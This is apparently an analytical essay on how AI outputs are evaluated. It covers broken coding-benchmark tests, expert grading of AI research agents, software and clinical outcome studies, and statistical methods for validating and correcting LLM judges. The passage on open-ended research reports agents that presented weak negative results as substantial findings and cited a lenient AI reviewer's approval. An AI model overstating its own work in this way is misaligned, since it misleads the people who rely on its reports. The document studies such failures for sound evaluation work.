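METR's maintainers looked mostly at patches that had passed, so they mostly found bad work that the tests had accepted. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified instead examined 138 problems that models often failed. According to Epoch AI, at least 59.4% of these, or 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so an agent could lose 16 points even if all its solutions were correct.

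The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which makes overly strict tests worse. If a test requires a function name that the issue never mentions, an agent that has memorized the original fix will pass, while one that solves the problem from scratch will probably fail.

These results seem to conflict with METR's own check on tests that reject good work because the two checks measured different things. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue on which the tests had rejected a valid patch. They were judging whether a failed patch was in fact good, and most failed patches from older models were bad. OpenAI judged whether the tests would reject a good patch if an agent submitted one, and it had picked the problems where this was most likely. Weak agents seldom submit a good patch for a hard problem, so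 overly strict tests lower their scores only a little, but the effect grows as agents improve.

After the first audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, and then audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the 731 public tasks, 286 of which an automatic filter flagged as possibly broken. AI agents with access to the code investigated each flagged task several times, then a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). Five experienced engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

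Most of the broken tasks would cause good work to be rejected, because the tests required something that the instructions left out or the instructions pointed towards the wrong behaviour. The agents identified tests that let incomplete work pass as the main fault in 4.1% of tasks, and the engineers did so in 9.4%. These figures may be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had cleared. The filter used records of failed attempts, which are more likely to expose strict tests than lenient ones.

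The best models nevertheless pass 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so a model with this score must pass at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it must pass at least 105. Lenient tests can't account for all of these, since they were the main fault in about 30 tasks by one count and 69 by the other. The model must sometimes meet requirements that the instructions omit, perhaps because it can infer them from the surrounding code or because its training data included the original solution. The reviewers may also have mistaken some difficult tasks for broken ones.

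Answer keys in mathematics contain errors too. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. When a stored answer is wrong, an automatic check rejects every correct answer and accepts only the same wrong answer.

Errors in both directions can partly cancel out. Suppose that a share q of an agent's patches is good, and that the tests reject a share f of the good patches and accept a share h of the bad ones. Then

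pass rate = q(1 − f) + (1 − q)h

With q = 50% and f = h = 30%, the pass rate is 50%, which equals q even though the tests misjudge 30% of the patches. An agent with q = 90% would have a pass rate of 66%, so a 40-point improvement in q would raise the pass rate by only 16 points.

If developers train an agent on the test results, tests that are too strict encourage it to guess what the test's author had in mind, while tests that are too lenient reward it for wrong work. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) mentions a lenient test in physics, where an AI coding agent's program passed its numerical tests but the supervising physicist noticed that one of the calculations was physically invalid.

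### Researchers grading an agent's answer to their own question

Open-ended research has no answer key, so the only immediate check is expert opinion. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when tabular data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for computing. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. On a scale of 1 to 6, one received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

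The agents did all the engineering without help, and the graders found a few minor results interesting. But the agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small or hand-picked datasets, dropped those ideas when early results were disappointing, and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Viet Nguyen, who graded one of the papers, described its main inference as "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

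The study also provides a small test of judge models, because the agents could ask AI reviewers for comments. One reviewer saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the same objections as the human graders, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. Another AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether the stricter reviewer was the better judge, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record on two bad papers.

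Two rejections are also too few to show how often agents fail. If agents produced an acceptable paper 70% of the time, two failures in a row would still happen 9% of the time. The study does show that a leading agent with generous resources can fail at research that good researchers considered worthwhile, and its logs show in detail how the agent failed. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions, so the problems weren't unique to Claude or to the software that ran it.

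METR's maintainers didn't know who had written each patch, but these graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also already chosen their own approach to the question and are co-authors of the study. No human attempt went through the same grading, so there is no equivalent of the 68% baseline. A baseline would be useful because expert verdicts on papers are noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, in 2014 and again in 2021, the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Noise probably doesn't explain scores of 1 and 2 from confident graders, but it could easily explain a score near the threshold.

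### More code, but not as much more software

Even a good expert review is a prediction about how the output will work in use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared coding activity with later outcomes, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, the changes developers record, by 40%. The total increase reached 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous ones. Releases, the finished versions users can install, rose by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

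They attribute this pattern to human bottlenecks. AI can write code faster, but people still have to do other work before a release, and AI effort is a poor substitute for theirs. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, where 0 would mean that they are useful only in fixed proportions. In economists' standard formula for combining two inputs, with equal weights for AI effort A and human effort H, this gives

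output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A and H both start at 1 and A rises to 2.8, an increase of 180%, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but the example shows how a large increase in code could produce a modest increase in finished software.

A company that counted commits would therefore overestimate how much its agents had contributed. But total app use isn't obviously a fairer measure. People have limited time for apps, so a useful new app may mainly draw users from other apps, and it may need years to attract them.

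*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 802 developers to study a software company that set out in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a patch submitted for merging.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that the company merged | 91% | 85% |
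| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

AI accounted for only part of the doubling. He and colleagues compared developers before and after they adopted the tools, allowed for changes across the company, and estimated the increase due to AI at about 46%. They found no sign that developers had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

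The merge rate fell only slightly, but an AI reviewer now covered most pull requests and people reviewed fewer of them. The patches may have been about as good as before, or they may have been worse and the review more lenient.

Reverts, which undo an earlier change, are more informative because they happen after the merge. Their share of pull requests fell slightly. But a revert requires someone to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change rather than repair it. He and colleagues acknowledge that merges and reverts miss many defects and don't measure maintainability. They conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

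The two studies are compatible because a merged pull request comes between a commit and a release. The company got more code through review, but He and colleagues didn't measure whether its customers benefited.

Code from AI agents can also do better than human code on one later outcome and worse on another. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that projects reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human commits, though the results varied between agents. But Xia and Miller found that agents' lines received corrective changes more often than human lines. Both findings could be right, because projects reverted only 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, and a corrective change may be a small repair to code that remains in use. The agents also did different work from people. About 55% of Claude Code's commits contained words associated with bug fixes, 1.32 times the human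 rate, and projects may be less likely to undo a bug fix than a new feature.

### Fewer clinical errors, but no clear difference for patients

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports both expert ratings and outcomes from a study of AI Consult at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. The tool used GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if it found a problem. Penda randomly gave it to about half of the clinicians at each clinic. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it.

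About a week later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. A difference this small could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

The error rates help explain why the outcomes were so similar. The published figures imply that physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, yet only about 4% of the patients who answered still felt ill. Many common illnesses clear up on their own, so most patients recovered even if their treatment was flawed, which left little room for better treatment to improve outcomes.

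The ratings have weaknesses too. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than expected by chance (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). They also judged the care from the notes, and by the end of the study clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490. Some of the improvement may therefore be in the notes rather than the care. This seems most likely for history-taking, where errors fell by 32%.

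The improvement in treatment looked larger when AI models rated the visits. Treatment errors were 21.5% lower in GPT-4.1's ratings and 19.1% lower in o3's, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that this could be Goodhart's law, because a language model had also been checking the notes as the clinicians wrote them. The difference could also come from noise in the physicians' ratings, since random mistakes make two groups look more alike and would understate the tool's effect. The models agreed with physicians more than physicians agreed with one another, but that doesn't show which explanation is right. OpenAI funded the study, and its employees took part in the analysis.

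One outcome, whether patients sought care elsewhere, would be a bad target. Of the patients who received medicines that physicians rated inappropriate, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think this reflects whether patients felt they had got the medicine they needed, justified or not. A clinic that tried to stop patients from going elsewhere might end up prescribing unnecessary antibiotics.

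A later trial at Penda, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), followed patients much more closely. It randomised 103 clinicians, enrolled 9,691 patients and lost contact with only 90. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

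Failures were slightly more common with the tool before the adjustment and less common after it, possibly because the two groups of patients weren't spread evenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 585 patients saw clinicians without the tool and 90 saw clinicians with it. At another, the numbers were 401 and 1,088. If treatment fails more often at the second clinic for other reasons, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is.

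The experts' ratings of a sample of 2,000 visits showed a much clearer benefit. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for diagnoses, notes and treatment plans alike. In both studies, the experts saw an improvement that the researchers couldn't detect in patients, so the ratings are unsafe to use as a surrogate endpoint for this tool.

Patients may still have benefited. The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take more than 30,000 patients, by the usual formula and with the trial's own allowance for differences between clinicians. In simulations, detecting an effect on rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions took more than 100,000. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a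 plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. If five is right and applies to all of Penda's 400,000 visits a year, the tool would prevent 2,000 treatment failures annually.

### Why outcomes are not automatically the better measure

An outcome depends on much more than the output being judged. Experts considered about 92% of the advice in 1,000 red alerts definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. If following an alert prevented 30% of treatment failures and clinicians followed one alert in five, failures would fall by only 6% among patients with alerts. Someone who looked only at patient outcomes might conclude that the advice was poor, when the main problem was that clinicians didn't follow it. Similarly, a software product can sell poorly even if a patch to its code is good.

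Measuring outcomes also involves judgement. The trial's definition of treatment failure included missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions, so physicians had to decide which cases counted. Software researchers similarly have to decide whether a change to old code was a correction. The person or program that makes these decisions is another evaluator and also needs to be checked.

Researchers never learn about some outcomes. Patients may not answer follow-up calls, and a bug that nobody notices doesn't lead to a revert. A company that reviews less code and monitors its products less carefully may therefore record fewer faults while shipping more of them.

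Later outcomes also take a long time to measure. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled their last patient in July 2025 and published in June 2026, by which time much stronger models than GPT-4o were available. They describe their results as a benchmark for a particular time rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do. Even with this delay, their 14-day follow-up may have been too short to capture all of the benefits. A developer who waited a year to see whether an agent's patches lasted would usually be learning about an agent that nobody still used, and such slow feedback is also of little use for training.

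Only outcomes can reveal a mistake that experts share, such as the doctors' belief that suppressing irregular heartbeats would save lives. A project can't wait for outcomes before merging each patch, but it can check whether patches its reviewers rated highly caused fewer problems later. To isolate the effect of the patches, it could randomly choose between two acceptable versions and follow both groups. The trial-level evidence that Weir and Taylor describe would require many such comparisons, and Penda's clinics have only two studies of essentially the same tool.

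## Passing judgement from people to a model

Maintainers who receive hundreds of agent patches a week can't review them all carefully, so a project may want a judge model to review some of them. High agreement between the model and people isn't enough to justify this, because maintainers also disagree with one another. Even a good judge has biases that the project can detect only if people keep labelling some of the patches.

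### The alternative annotator test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose testing whether a judge represents a group of people about as well as one of its members does. They recommend at least three annotators (the people who label the outputs) and say that 50 to 100 items are usually enough. Suppose three maintainers (Ana, Ben and Chloe) and the judge each accept or reject the same 100 patches.

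1. Leave Ana out. For each patch, work out how many of the other two maintainers the judge agrees with, and how many Ana agrees with.
2. Count the patches on which the judge does at least as well as Ana, then those on which Ana does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's share is higher than Ana's share minus an allowance, ε.
4. Repeat this with Ben and then Chloe left out, and correct for running several tests at once.
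5. The judge passes if it wins at least half of the comparisons, which means two out of three here.

Suppose the judge and Ana tie on 75 patches, Ana does better on 15 and the judge does better on 10. The judge does at least as well as Ana on 85% of patches, and Ana does at least as well as the judge on 90%, so the judge is five points behind, with a standard error of five points. If ε is 0.2, the judge wins, because a result this close would be very unlikely if the true gap were 20 points or more (p = 0.002). If ε is 0.1, it doesn't win, because the data can't rule out a gap of 10 points (p = 0.16).

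The allowance, ε, reflects the money and effort that the judge saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, so a judge may fall further behind an expert than behind a crowd worker and still qualify. This may be a sensible trade, but the project has to decide how much quality to give up, and that decision largely determines whether a judge qualifies. In their experiments, almost every model passed on almost every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and almost none did when it was below 0.05.

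On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with the suggested allowances and the right prompt. None passed on MT-Bench, the set of chatbot comparisons on which GPT-4 had agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another. The newer GPT-4o failed there, perhaps partly because each annotator had labelled only about 82 items. The burden of proof is on the judge, so a failure may just mean that there is too little evidence.

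Results also differed between criteria within one task. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models passed on features involving colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders, so a project should test each criterion separately. It should also check how often each label occurs. In a set of article summaries, people gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B, a small model, passed on consistency because it also gave the top score most of the time, even though its scores across that dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human ones. Such a judge would be little use for finding the few inconsistent summaries. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

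### What the test assumes about the humans

The test has no independent source of correct answers, so it uses the remaining annotators' verdicts as the best available approximation. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority verdict, or the average when the labels are numbers. If all three maintainers overlook the same security flaw, a judge that also overlooks it scores higher than one that catches it.

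When annotators label carelessly and rarely agree, even a mediocre judge can represent the group as well as they do. Someone could therefore recruit poor annotators to help a judge pass, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can't fully prevent this. They ask users to report how well the annotators agreed and to choose a smaller ε when agreement is low. A project with only one trusted expert can instead test whether the judge matches the expert better than less qualified people do.

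*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test for datasets in which different people label different items. The adapted test repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much agreement changes on a scale corrected for chance. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. If the humans' agreement is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so the mixed panel's agreement has to stay convincingly above 0.56.

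Under the default prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). This rose to 95 (47%) when Omar and colleagues counted each model's best result from up to five prompts, although trying several prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets. No model passed on four of the datasets, including one about loneliness where agreement between people was almost perfect, at 0.90. Replacing one human label with a model's reduced that agreement to between 0.18 and 0.61 under the default prompt, so a task that is clear to people can still be hard for a model judge.

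One dataset of small photographs came with independent correct labels, which made it possible to check the test itself. Of nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is encouraging, but people were right 94% of the time on these photographs. The test would be much less reliable on a task where people share a misconception because, as Omar and colleagues state, it can't detect errors that the judge shares with the humans. Passing also means little when people barely agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

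A model can also pass overall while disagreeing with some groups of annotators. Omar and colleagues tested models on a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, and four passed when all the annotators were pooled. Only one, Gemma-3-12B, passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

Both tests measure whether a judge can replace one annotator. Replacing all three maintainers is a bigger step, because individual mistakes partly cancel out when three people vote, while a judge tends to repeat its mistakes across runs.

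### Correcting the judge's average

A judge that passes can still be too lenient on average. Suppose a project wants to know what share of an agent's patches its maintainers would accept. The judge accepts 80% of 10,000 patches. The maintainers label a separate random sample of 200 and accept 70% of them, while the judge accepts 78% of the same 200. Prediction-powered inference, a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines these figures:

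estimate = judge's mean on the large set + mean of (human − judge) on the labelled sample

= 0.80 + (0.70 − 0.78) = 0.72

The estimate is higher than the maintainers' 70% acceptance rate because the labelled patches seem to have been slightly worse than the rest. The judge accepted 78% of them, compared with 80% of the large set. The confidence interval is valid however good or bad the judge is, but a poor judge makes it wider.

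The uncertainty has two parts, one for each sample:

variance = Var(judge) / N + Var(human − judge) / n

Here N is the number of items that only the judge scored, and n is the number that people labelled. For pass-or-fail verdicts, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula in which Var(human − judge) is the rate of disagreement minus the square of the average gap. Suppose that, of the 200 labelled patches, the judge accepted 24 that the maintainers rejected and rejected 8 that they accepted. They disagree on 16%, and the gap is 8 points, so

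variance = 0.16 / 10,000 + (0.16 − 0.0064) / 200 = 0.000016 + 0.000768

The labelled sample accounts for 98% of the variance, so adding human labels would narrow the 95% interval much more than adding judge verdicts. The interval is 72% plus or minus 5.5 points, and increasing the judge verdicts from 10,000 to a million would reduce the margin only to 5.4 points.

| Human labels | Margin with people alone | Margin with the judge added |
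|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.0 points | 7.7 points |
| 200 | 6.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 400 | 4.5 points | 3.9 points |
| 800 | 3.2 points | 2.8 points |

With 200 human labels, the judge's 10,000 verdicts are worth about 68 additional labels. If the project had ignored the human labels and used only the judge's average, it would have reported 80% with a margin of only 0.8 points, and that figure would probably have been wrong.

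A judge that disagrees with people too often makes the estimate less precise. If the maintainers and the judge disagreed on 30% of the 200 patches, with the same average gap, the margin would be about 7.5 points, compared with 6.4 for the maintainers alone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) similarly finds that a corrected judge is more precise than people alone only for certain combinations of the judge's error rates and the worker's quality. PPI++, a later version of prediction-powered inference, addresses this by weighting the judge's contribution. In the original example, the best weight is about 0.65, which moves the estimate to 71.3% and reduces the margin to 5.1 points, as much as about 109 additional labels would.

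The correction also depends on how the project chooses the items people label. If maintainers look only at patches that seem suspicious, the gap on those patches may differ greatly from the gap on the rest. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work applying the method to AI evaluation assumes that earlier results don't influence the choice of items, though some newer versions allow a team to decide what to label as it goes.

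The reference labels should also come from people, but they don't always. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored only 15 of 54 code samples, and a model calibrated to those experts scored the other 39. The paper calls this a real weakness. Correcting a judge with such labels mostly brings it closer to the model that produced them. Adding more judges doesn't remove the need for human labels either. According to *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026), the team needs labels to combine the judges and then to check the combination.

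### Why a weaker judge can at most halve the labels

A better correction method might seem likely to reduce the need for human labels much further. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that there is a limit. Let b be the share of tasks that the worker gets right according to the true labels, and let a be the share of its outputs on which the judge's verdict matches the true label. If both labels are pass or fail, and

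0.5 ≤ a ≤ b

then no unbiased method can reduce the number of true labels needed for a given precision by more than half, however many verdicts the judge provides. The condition means that the judge is no better at judging the worker's outputs than the worker is at producing them. The theorem assumes that the team samples items at random and uses only the labels and verdicts, without modelling how they depend on the task.

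The first part of the proof shows that no unbiased method has a lower variance than prediction-powered inference with the best weight. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, that method can remove only the variation in the true labels that the verdicts predict. If ρ is the correlation between the two, the number of labels needed falls by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

The second part shows that ρ² can't exceed one half. Dorner and colleagues first prove this by checking every combination of error rates that could produce the maximum, but their proof for judges that give probabilities is easier to follow:

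- The variance of the true labels is b(1 − b).
- Convert each verdict into r, the probability that an output with that verdict is good. The variance that remains once the verdict is known is the average of r(1 − r).
- A judge that reports r is wrong, on average, by 2r(1 − r). With probability r the output is good and the judge's error is 1 − r, and with probability 1 − r it is bad and the error is r. The remaining variance is therefore half of the judge's average error.
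- If the judge's average error is at least as large as the worker's error rate, 1 − b, the remaining variance is at least (1 − b)/2.
- Dividing this by b(1 − b) shows that at least 1/(2b) of the original variance remains. Since b can't exceed 1, this is always at least half.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that the condition still applies when a judge's pass-or-fail verdicts are converted into probabilities. The steps above give a limit of 2b, which is slightly lower than two. If the worker is right 70% of the time, a judge that is no better can reduce the labels needed by a factor of at most 1.4.

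Judges usually save less than this limit. In experiments with multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when the leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting the judge report probabilities increased the saving, but it stayed below a factor of two when the worker was stronger than the judge. These models are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models a team uses.

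A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the worker can save more, but this doesn't guarantee a large saving. If it makes a tenth as many mistakes, the limit on the saving rises to a factor of 20. In the example with 200 labelled patches, the judge was wrong on 16% of them and the maintainers rejected 30%, so the judge made about half as many mistakes as the agent. That put the limit at a factor of 3.75, but the actual saving was only a factor of about 1.5.

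### When workers overtake their judges

As an agent improves, an unchanged judge becomes less useful for measuring it. Suppose the judge agrees with the true labels 90% of the time. If the agent gets 60% of its tasks right, the same reasoning shows that the judge can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most 4.8, so a team that would otherwise need 1,000 labels needs at least 208. If the agent improves to 95%, the maximum factor is 1.9, and the team needs at least 526. People therefore have to keep labelling when labelling is hardest, since a strong agent's remaining mistakes are likely to be subtle.

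An uncorrected judge can rank strong workers in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Worker A gets the same 70 right and 10 more, and worker B gets the same 70 right and 20 more. If they are graded against the judge's answers, A scores 90 and B scores 80, although B is the better worker. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions when every worker correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus others. Real models' correct answers don't overlap this neatly, but the researchers found that Llama 3 70B, used as a judge, also ranked ten leading models badly out of order.

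A project can avoid the limit by giving the judge an advantage over the worker. A judge that has the correct answer or can run hidden tests may make far fewer mistakes than an agent working from the bug report alone. Some tasks are also easier to check than to do. But the judge loses most of its advantage if the agent can run the same tests before submitting a patch.

The theorem limits only the savings in measuring a worker's average quality, so a weaker judge can still be useful for individual patches. A judge that catches one serious fault in three could be well worth running before a human review. The theorem applies to any cheap evaluator, including people. Dorner and colleagues note that poorly instructed crowd workers are of little value once the worker being evaluated is more accurate than their majority vote.

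Experts can eventually have the same problem. Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's scores towards the experts' labels, so if those labels are wrong 5% of the time, a perfect worker scores only 95%. More labels of the same kind make the estimate more precise but don't remove this error. The project then needs evidence that doesn't depend on the experts' opinion, such as a formal proof or what happens when people use the output.

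### Ranking workers without human labels

*Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that a team can identify the best of several agents from pass-or-fail verdicts, without human labels, if the judge is more likely to pass good work than bad and has the same error rates for every agent. Suppose the judge passes 60% of one agent's patches and 72% of another's. If it accepts 90% of good patches and 30% of bad ones, the true shares of good patches are 50% and 70%. If it accepts 80% of good patches and 40% of bad ones, they are 50% and 80%. The second agent is better in both cases, but the team can't tell from the verdicts alone by how much.

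With three or more possible scores, even unlimited data may not be enough to recover the agents' ranking. For example, a judge might be good at telling terrible work from mediocre work but poor at telling mediocre from excellent. Different assumptions about where the judge is weak could then favour different agents, so Vossler and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis under different assumptions and reporting how much the ranking changes.

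The assumption of equal error rates is also a strong one. It fails if the judge favours a model trained on the judge's own text, or if one worker has learned to make its mistakes more convincing. Without reference labels, a team cannot directly tell whether either has happened.

### Calibrating scores to outcomes

Calibrating a judge means measuring what happened to outputs with each score. Without calibration, a score of 8 out of 10 doesn't make clear how likely a patch is to last. Suppose 70% of patches that scored 8 still worked after three months, compared with 40% of those that scored 5. If half of a new agent's patches score 8 and half score 5, the project can predict that 55% will still work after three months.

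The prediction assumes that an 8 means the same for the new agent as for the old one. Prentice similarly required a surrogate endpoint's link to the outcome to be the same whichever treatment a patient receives. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) provides a way to test this assumption. A team first calibrates cheap scores against an expensive measure, such as expert judgement or user satisfaction, on a small sample. For each new system, it then collects the expensive measure on another small sample and checks whether the calibrated scores are still right on average. If the project followed 100 of the new agent's patches and only 40 lasted, the result would be 15 points below the prediction, or about three standard errors, and the project should stop relying on the old calibration.

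Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 chatbot prompts and five systems, with a measure that cost 16 times as much as the judge. Using the expensive measure on only 5% of the sample, the method ranked 99% of pairs of systems correctly at a fourteenth of the cost. The average across all their settings was 94%. Confidence intervals based on the raw judge scores never contained the true value, while the calibrated intervals did about 95% of the time. One system, which they designed to be adversarial, failed the check, so the method gave no estimate of its quality.

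The cost saving may be smaller in practice. At these prices, using the expensive measure on 5% of every system's answers would cut costs about ninefold, so the fourteenfold figure probably comes from sharing one labelled sample among all five systems. Checking each new system would offset some of that extra saving. The experiment also provides little evidence about outcomes that take months to appear, because a team may already have replaced the agent by the time it has measured them. Even a successful calibration mainly corrects estimates of average quality and doesn't make the judge better at choosing between two drafts with the same score.

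### When people revise the standard while grading

All of these methods treat the human labels as fixed, but people often work out what they want only as they grade. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira, 2024) calls this criteria drift and describes it in a study of EvalGen, a tool that helps users write criteria for automatic evaluators and compare the results with their own grades. Users needed criteria to grade, but grading changed their criteria, and some criteria depended on the particular outputs they had seen.

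A maintainer might at first judge patches only by whether they fix the bug. After fifty patches, she notices that the agent keeps adding code to handle errors that can't occur, and she starts rejecting patches that contain it. Her later labels may be better than her earlier ones, but the two sets measure different things.

Drift can seriously distort a corrected estimate. Suppose that, in the example with 200 labels, the maintainers accepted 76% of the first 100 patches and 64% of the last 100, while the judge accepted 78% of each. The correction gives 78% under the early standard and 66% under the later one. The combined figure of 72% matches neither standard, and its confidence interval doesn't show the problem. A project can detect drift by presenting patches in random order and repeating some early ones near the end. If the maintainers give those patches different verdicts the second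 time, they should write down the new standard and relabel the earlier patches before using any of them to correct the judge.

The statistical methods have improved since 2024, but even AltRA-Test takes the labels on each item as given. Other researchers have tried to make use of the drift in criteria. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, for instance, adds criteria during training by comparing the worker's outputs. This can catch faults that nobody anticipated, but it makes a rising score harder to interpret because the standard is changing along with the worker. A project that revises its criteria therefore has to rescore some old outputs under the new criteria to tell whether the worker has improved.

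## Replacing one judge model with another

A project's scores can also change when its criteria stay the same, because a supplier has replaced the model that applies them. Suppose an agent's patches average 6.8 out of 10 in March and 7.4 in April. If the judge changed in between, the agent may not have improved. Two models can weight the criteria in the same rubric differently, or apply different standards for a 7. The new scores aren't necessarily more accurate either, since Yang and colleagues found that most upgrades between neighbouring models brought no clear gain in accuracy.

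### Three ways a judge can change

Zhang and Yang describe version v of a judge as a function that turns an output x into a score s:

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v)

Here z(x) is the judge's list of assessments of x on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights w_v determine how much each criterion counts, and w_v · z(x) is the weighted sum of the assessments. The offset b_v raises or lowers the total for every output. The function g_v converts the total into a score on the scale that users see, and a higher total always gives a higher score. A new version of the judge can change the weights, the offset or the conversion.

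If only the offset changes, every total moves by the same amount and the outputs stay in the same order. Zhang and Yang call this a change of origin. Anyone who knows the old score can work back to the total and replace the offset:

new score = g(g⁻¹(old score) − b_old + b_new)

A team can convert its old scores, or just move its pass mark. If it does neither, some outputs near the pass mark will switch from accepted to rejected, or the other way round.

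A new judge model can rank the same outputs differently if it weights the criteria differently. For example, the old judge might give soundness a weight of 0.6 and novelty 0.4, and the new judge might reverse those weights.

| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 6.4 | 6.6 |

The old judge ranks A above B, but the new judge reverses that order. The old judge gives A and C the same score, while the new judge scores C a full point higher, so no formula can compute the new scores from the old ones alone. Zhang and Yang prove that some pairs must swap places whenever the new weights aren't proportional to the old ones, provided the outputs are varied enough. Pairs like A and C show why. If A were very slightly better, the old judge would prefer it to C, but the new judge would still prefer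 C.

The judge loses resolution if g becomes almost flat over the range where most outputs fall. Suppose the new version gives a 7 to nearly every total between 5 and 8. Proposals A, B and C then all get a 7, even though the judge still assesses them differently. Converting the old scores is pointless in this case because they would all become 7s.

### What happened in three upgrades

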